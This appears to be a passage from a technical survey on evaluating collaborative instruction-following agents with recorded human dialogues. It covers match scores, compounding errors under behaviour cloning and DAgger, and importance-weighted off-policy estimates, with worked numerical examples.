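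| WebLINX | Each navigator turn | Page, recent actions and messages | – | Human's move, with part credit | Familiar and new websites | No reply |
| CoDraw, clarification | Each Teller message | Dialogue and canvas | – | Whether the human asked | By game | No reply |
| TEACh, partial tasks | Messages | History and state of the home | No earlier dialogue, or no object handled | Human's changes to the home | Familiar and new rooms | No reply |
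| CerealBar | Each instruction | Instruction and map | Games with badly marked instructions | Human's cards and position; points | By game | Continues as recorded |
| Playhouse suite | A fixed point after a request | Replayed opening | All but 160 chosen scenarios | Raters' judgement | Recordings kept out of training | Stands still |
| Decision-oriented dialogue | Halfway, three quarters, or before the final proposal | Dialogue and each role's information | – | Value of the final decision | No training | A model replies |

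Only the decision-oriented dialogues of Lin and colleagues can give the model a reply to what it did, and that reply also comes from a model. A test that ends after one move can use the human's move as the answer key, but one that lets the agent continue usually needs a rater or a program to judge results that the human never produced.

When researchers removed items, it was often because the human's actions didn't fit the instructions, so the tests contain fewer misunderstandings than live sessions.

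Most of the splits test on new tasks or places, but not on new people. ALMANAC is an exception, because each of its 50 players took part in only one session. In Minecraft, 40 volunteers played the 509 games between them, so many of the test players probably appear in the training games too. A trained model's score can therefore partly reflect the habits of particular people in the training data.

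Even with a careful design, a match score (any score for agreement with the recorded human) can differ from success with a live one.

### Several good moves, one recorded move

Suppose a red jar stands in the middle of the shelf, and the giver says "put a blue jar next to it". The follower can put the blue jar on the right, put it on the left, or ask which side. All three are good moves, and people choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the recording contains only one person's choice.

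| Agent | Expected match score | Share of good moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts the jar on the right | 0.50 | 100% |
| Chooses as people do | 0.38 | 100% |
| Always asks | 0.20 | 100% |
| Puts the jar on the right 90% of the time, otherwise takes the red jar away | 0.45 | 90% |

The highest possible score is the probability of the most common move, here 0.5. An agent that makes each move as often as people do scores the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The agent that sometimes takes the red jar away outscores two agents that never make a wrong move.

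Two people would also make the same choice 38% of the time, so a second person would score 0.38, which is below the highest possible score. A model that scored 0.45 would be better than that person only at guessing what somebody else had done.

Scoring by log probability changes the order of the agents. An agent that gives the three moves their human probabilities has an average penalty of about 1.03, the lowest possible. The penalty is 2.31 for an agent that gives 98% to the right-hand side and 1% to each of the other moves, and 3.69 for one that gives 98% to asking instead. The agent that varies as people do now scores best, but the one that nearly always asks still scores worst. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that many of the stronger Playhouse agents had log probabilities close to the achievable limit, which made the measure useful mainly for weak agents.

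Items with several good answers can also hide differences on items with one clear answer. Suppose each kind makes up half of a test. A good follower gets 95% of the clear items right. On the rest it chooses as people do, which matches the recorded move 38% of the time, so its total is 66.5%. A weaker follower gets 75% of the clear items right. On the rest it always picks the most common move, which matches 50% of the time, so its total is 62.5%. The two differ by 20 points on the clear items but by only four points overall.

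Researchers seldom give the same item to several people, so we mostly don't know how many real items are like this. In LIGHT, selected people matched the recorded action 62% of the time. In the CoDraw pilot, people did about as well as chance at predicting whether the original Drawer asked for clarification. Madureira and Schlangen also cite a 2013 experiment by Stoyanchev and colleagues on scripted dialogues with words missing, in which three annotators had an absolute agreement of only 39%.

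People vary in their wording too. When the pilot's annotators asked a question, its similarity to the original Drawer's question averaged between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on the annotator. GPT-5.5's messages as the ALMANAC Follower scored 0.32 and 0.36 on a similar measure. The comparison is rough because the messages were of different kinds and the embeddings may have differed. Still, it suggests that a score in this range doesn't necessarily mean the model said something wrong.

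Whole sessions also vary in length. ALMANAC's training sessions average 118 actions with a standard deviation of 88, and Chen and colleagues take this spread as a sign that pairs had very different collaboration styles.

Judging the result avoids most of this problem. In the Playhouse suite, for example, raters can accept any good continuation. The average player scored about 73%, but the DeepMind team reports that experts can come close to 100%.

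### Errors that build up

Most items start from a situation that people reached, but a live agent has to act from wherever its own earlier moves have left it. If it gets 95% of steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete about 36% of 20-step runs without an error (0.95<sup>20</sup>). To complete 90% without an error, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

Errors are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few hard sessions, more of the other runs will be error-free. But an error can also put the agent in a situation its training never covered, where another error is more likely.

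This is a particular risk for behaviour cloning, because its training, like a match score, covers only situations that people reached.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. The bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T<sup>2</sup>ε

J is the expected total cost of a T-step run, π is the learner, and π* is the expert it copies. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert reaches.

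The bound holds if the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1 and ε is the true error rate in those situations, not just the rate on the training examples. It holds whether or not the learner can recover. The learner departs from the expert's behaviour at some point with probability at most Tε, and it may then incur the full penalty at each of up to T steps. Multiplying Tε by T gives T<sup>2</sup>ε.

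The table shows this for 20-step runs, with each wrong step adding 1 to the total. The fourth column gives the total if every step after the first error is also wrong.

| Accuracy per step | Error-free runs | Wrong steps if each error is put right at once | Wrong steps if the first error spoils the rest | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1.0 | 7.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
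| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.4 |

At 95% accuracy, the bound isn't useful, because a 20-step run can't have more than 20 wrong steps anyway. At 99%, doubling the length to 40 steps raises the number of wrong steps in the fourth column from 2.0 to 7.2, close to the fourfold increase expected if errors grow with the square of the length.

The bound describes the worst case, but some problems do show this growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen. A model learns to predict the next output in a sequence from the correct previous one, then has to work from its own previous output. By the formula the paper quotes, a model with a 5% error rate when given the correct previous output makes about six mistakes in 20 steps when using its own, instead of one.

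When the expert is a person in a recording, the bound compares the learner with that person, not with perfect play, so a model that copies a clumsy Builder will also be clumsy. The bound's ε also counts harmless differences as errors. In the blue jar example, even the best predictor differs from the human half the time, so ε is 0.5 and the bound is useless, although the predictor never makes a bad move.

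### Corrections in the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues improved on behaviour cloning with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the bound becomes

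J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

The error rate is now measured in situations that the successive learners reached. The new quantity, u, is the maximum extra cost from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the total extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 2, T = 20 and ε = 0.05, the term uTε is 2, compared with 20 under the earlier bound. This comparison is only approximate because the two error rates cover different situations. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again.

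DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on two video games, one with a human expert and the other with a planning program as the expert. It is harder to apply to recorded dialogues, because the expert has to say what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and the human follower is no longer available. In CerealBar, Suhr and colleagues could use a program in place of the expert when the agent was in the wrong position, but not when it had selected the wrong cards.

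### A partner who repairs errors

Calculations of how errors build up often leave out the other person. Suppose a live partner has a 50% chance of getting the pair back on track at each step after an error. At 95% accuracy, about 1.7 of 20 steps would go wrong, compared with 7.8 without repairs. Over 40 steps, about 3.6 would go wrong, so the number of wrong steps grows in proportion to length, not to its square.

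A match score can be too high for an agent whose errors build up unnoticed, and too low for one whose errors a partner would easily have corrected. Running the whole recording from the start can still mislead, because the recorded partner corrects only the recorded human's mistakes. CerealBar's automated follower, for example, came much closer to human scores with live leaders than with replayed ones.

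Repair depends on the partner noticing the error and being willing to deal with it. A giver who can't see the follower's work has to rely on the follower's reports, and may not discover a mistake until much later.

### Replies that the recording doesn't contain

A recorded partner was replying to what the human did, so the replies may no longer fit once an agent does something different. If each of an agent's moves independently matches the recording with probability 0.6, only 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%, of ten-move recordings stay valid to the end.

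| Moves so far | Recordings still valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

If the partner replies after every move, on average about 1.5 of the ten recorded replies would come after the same moves the agent had made.

An exact match is stricter than necessary. If a navigator says "okay" where the human said "alright", the instructor's next message will still make sense. The relevant probability is the chance that a move leaves the recorded reply sensible, which may be well above 0.6. But even at 0.9, only 35% of ten-move recordings would stay valid.

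The missing replies also limit what a model can learn. Madureira and Schlangen cite Rieser and Lemon's 2011 objection that supervised learning can't explore new dialogue strategies, because the recording contains only the outcomes of what people actually did. A follower might save time by asking three questions at the start, but if nobody in the corpus did this, the recordings can't show whether it works.

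### Estimating live success by reweighting

Off-policy evaluation may offer a way around the missing replies. It uses sessions in which somebody else made the choices to estimate how well an agent would do. The simplest version, importance weighting, gives more weight to sessions in which the person acted as the agent probably would have.

Suppose 100 recorded followers received the same ambiguous instruction. Twenty asked for clarification, and 18 of those pairs succeeded. The other 80 guessed, and 48 of those pairs succeeded. An agent would ask with probability 0.6 and guess with probability 0.4.

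People asked with probability 0.2, so each session with a question gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. Each session with a guess gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The agent's estimated success rate is

(18 × 3 + 48 × 0.5) / 100 = 78%

The match score would rank possible followers quite differently:

| Follower | Expected match with the recorded human | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 80% | 60% |
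| Asks 60% of the time | 44% | 78% |
| Always asks | 20% | 90% |

For a session with several moves, the weight is a product of ratios:

w = Π<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) / μ(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>)

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the follower's move at step t, and h<sub>t</sub> is the history up to then. The agent would make that move with probability π and the human with probability μ. The estimate is the average, across sessions, of each session's weight times its result.

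The formula doesn't need a model of the partner if the partner would respond to the same history the same way whoever the follower was, because the partner's probabilities then cancel out. This assumption can fail when partners know or suspect they are working with a machine. CerealBar leaders, for example, wrote shorter instructions to the automated follower.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that people in the recordings must sometimes have made each move the agent might make. If nobody asked for clarification, there are no such sessions to give more weight to, and the recordings can't show what asking would achieve.

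Even with overlap, an estimate from long sessions can depend on very few of them. If an agent always makes one particular move in each situation, and people make that move 60% of the time, about six of 1,000 ten-move sessions would match the agent throughout. Each of those would get a weight of 1/0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 165, and the rest would get zero, so the estimate would rest on about six sessions.

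If an agent varies its moves, the evaluation can use more of the sessions, but their weights still become very uneven. Suppose people choose equally between two moves at each step, and the agent chooses one of them 75% of the time. Each step multiplies a session's weight by 1.5 or 0.5. After ten steps, 1,000 sessions are about as informative as 107 equally weighted ones, and after 20 steps, about 12.

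A more basic problem is that human logs record what people did but not the probability that they would do it. In the example, 100 people faced the same instruction, so it was easy to estimate that 20% would ask. In a real corpus, almost every history occurs only once, so researchers would have to train a model to estimate the probabilities, and its errors would multiply. If it underestimated each probability enough to make each move's ratio 10% too high, the weight after ten moves would be about 2.6 times its correct value.

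Messages make this even harder, because a person is very unlikely to write any one exact sentence, and an agent may never produce the same one. Grouping messages by purpose, such as "asks about size", would increase the overlap, but only if the partner would respond similarly to every message in the group.

The log may also leave out the reason for a choice. Perhaps the 20 followers who asked were more careful and would have succeeded more often anyway. Giving their sessions more weight would then exaggerate the benefit of asking.

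Logs from automated followers are more suitable because software can save the probability of each action as the agent takes it. Suhr and Artzi used such probabilities to train their CerealBar follower. In principle, sessions between people and one version of an agent could help predict how well a similar version would perform, if the earlier version sometimes tried different moves.

### When a match score is informative

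A match score is most informative when an item has one clear right answer. Researchers can check whether it does by giving the item to several people who know the task. If 95% of them make the same move, the best possible score is 0.95, and an agent that disagrees is probably wrong. Scoring can also ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order in which a Builder places blocks.

The agent should also have only a few steps to take before the human can respond. At 95% accuracy per step, 86% of three-step stretches would be free of errors, so the single-step score is fairly close to the success rate.

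Finally, the outcome should depend little on the partner's reply. Putting a named jar in a numbered place meets this condition, because the result is right or wrong whatever the giver says next. Asking a question doesn't, because its value depends on the answer.

The revised Minecraft items come fairly close to meeting all three conditions. Jayannavar and colleagues judged that most of them have a single correct result, which usually takes only a few moves and doesn't depend on a reply. A model that fails many of these items has a real weakness in following instructions. Predicting when a follower will ask for clarification is furthest from meeting the conditions, because people disagree about when to ask and the benefit of asking depends on the reply.

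Many tests contain both kinds of item. In ALMANAC's test sessions, players labelled about 42% of their actions, on average, as carrying out an agreed plan. They labelled about half as confirming something, exchanging information, repairing a mistake or waiting for the partner. Researchers could use these labels to report a separate match score for each group, and would have more reason to trust the score for actions that carried out a plan.
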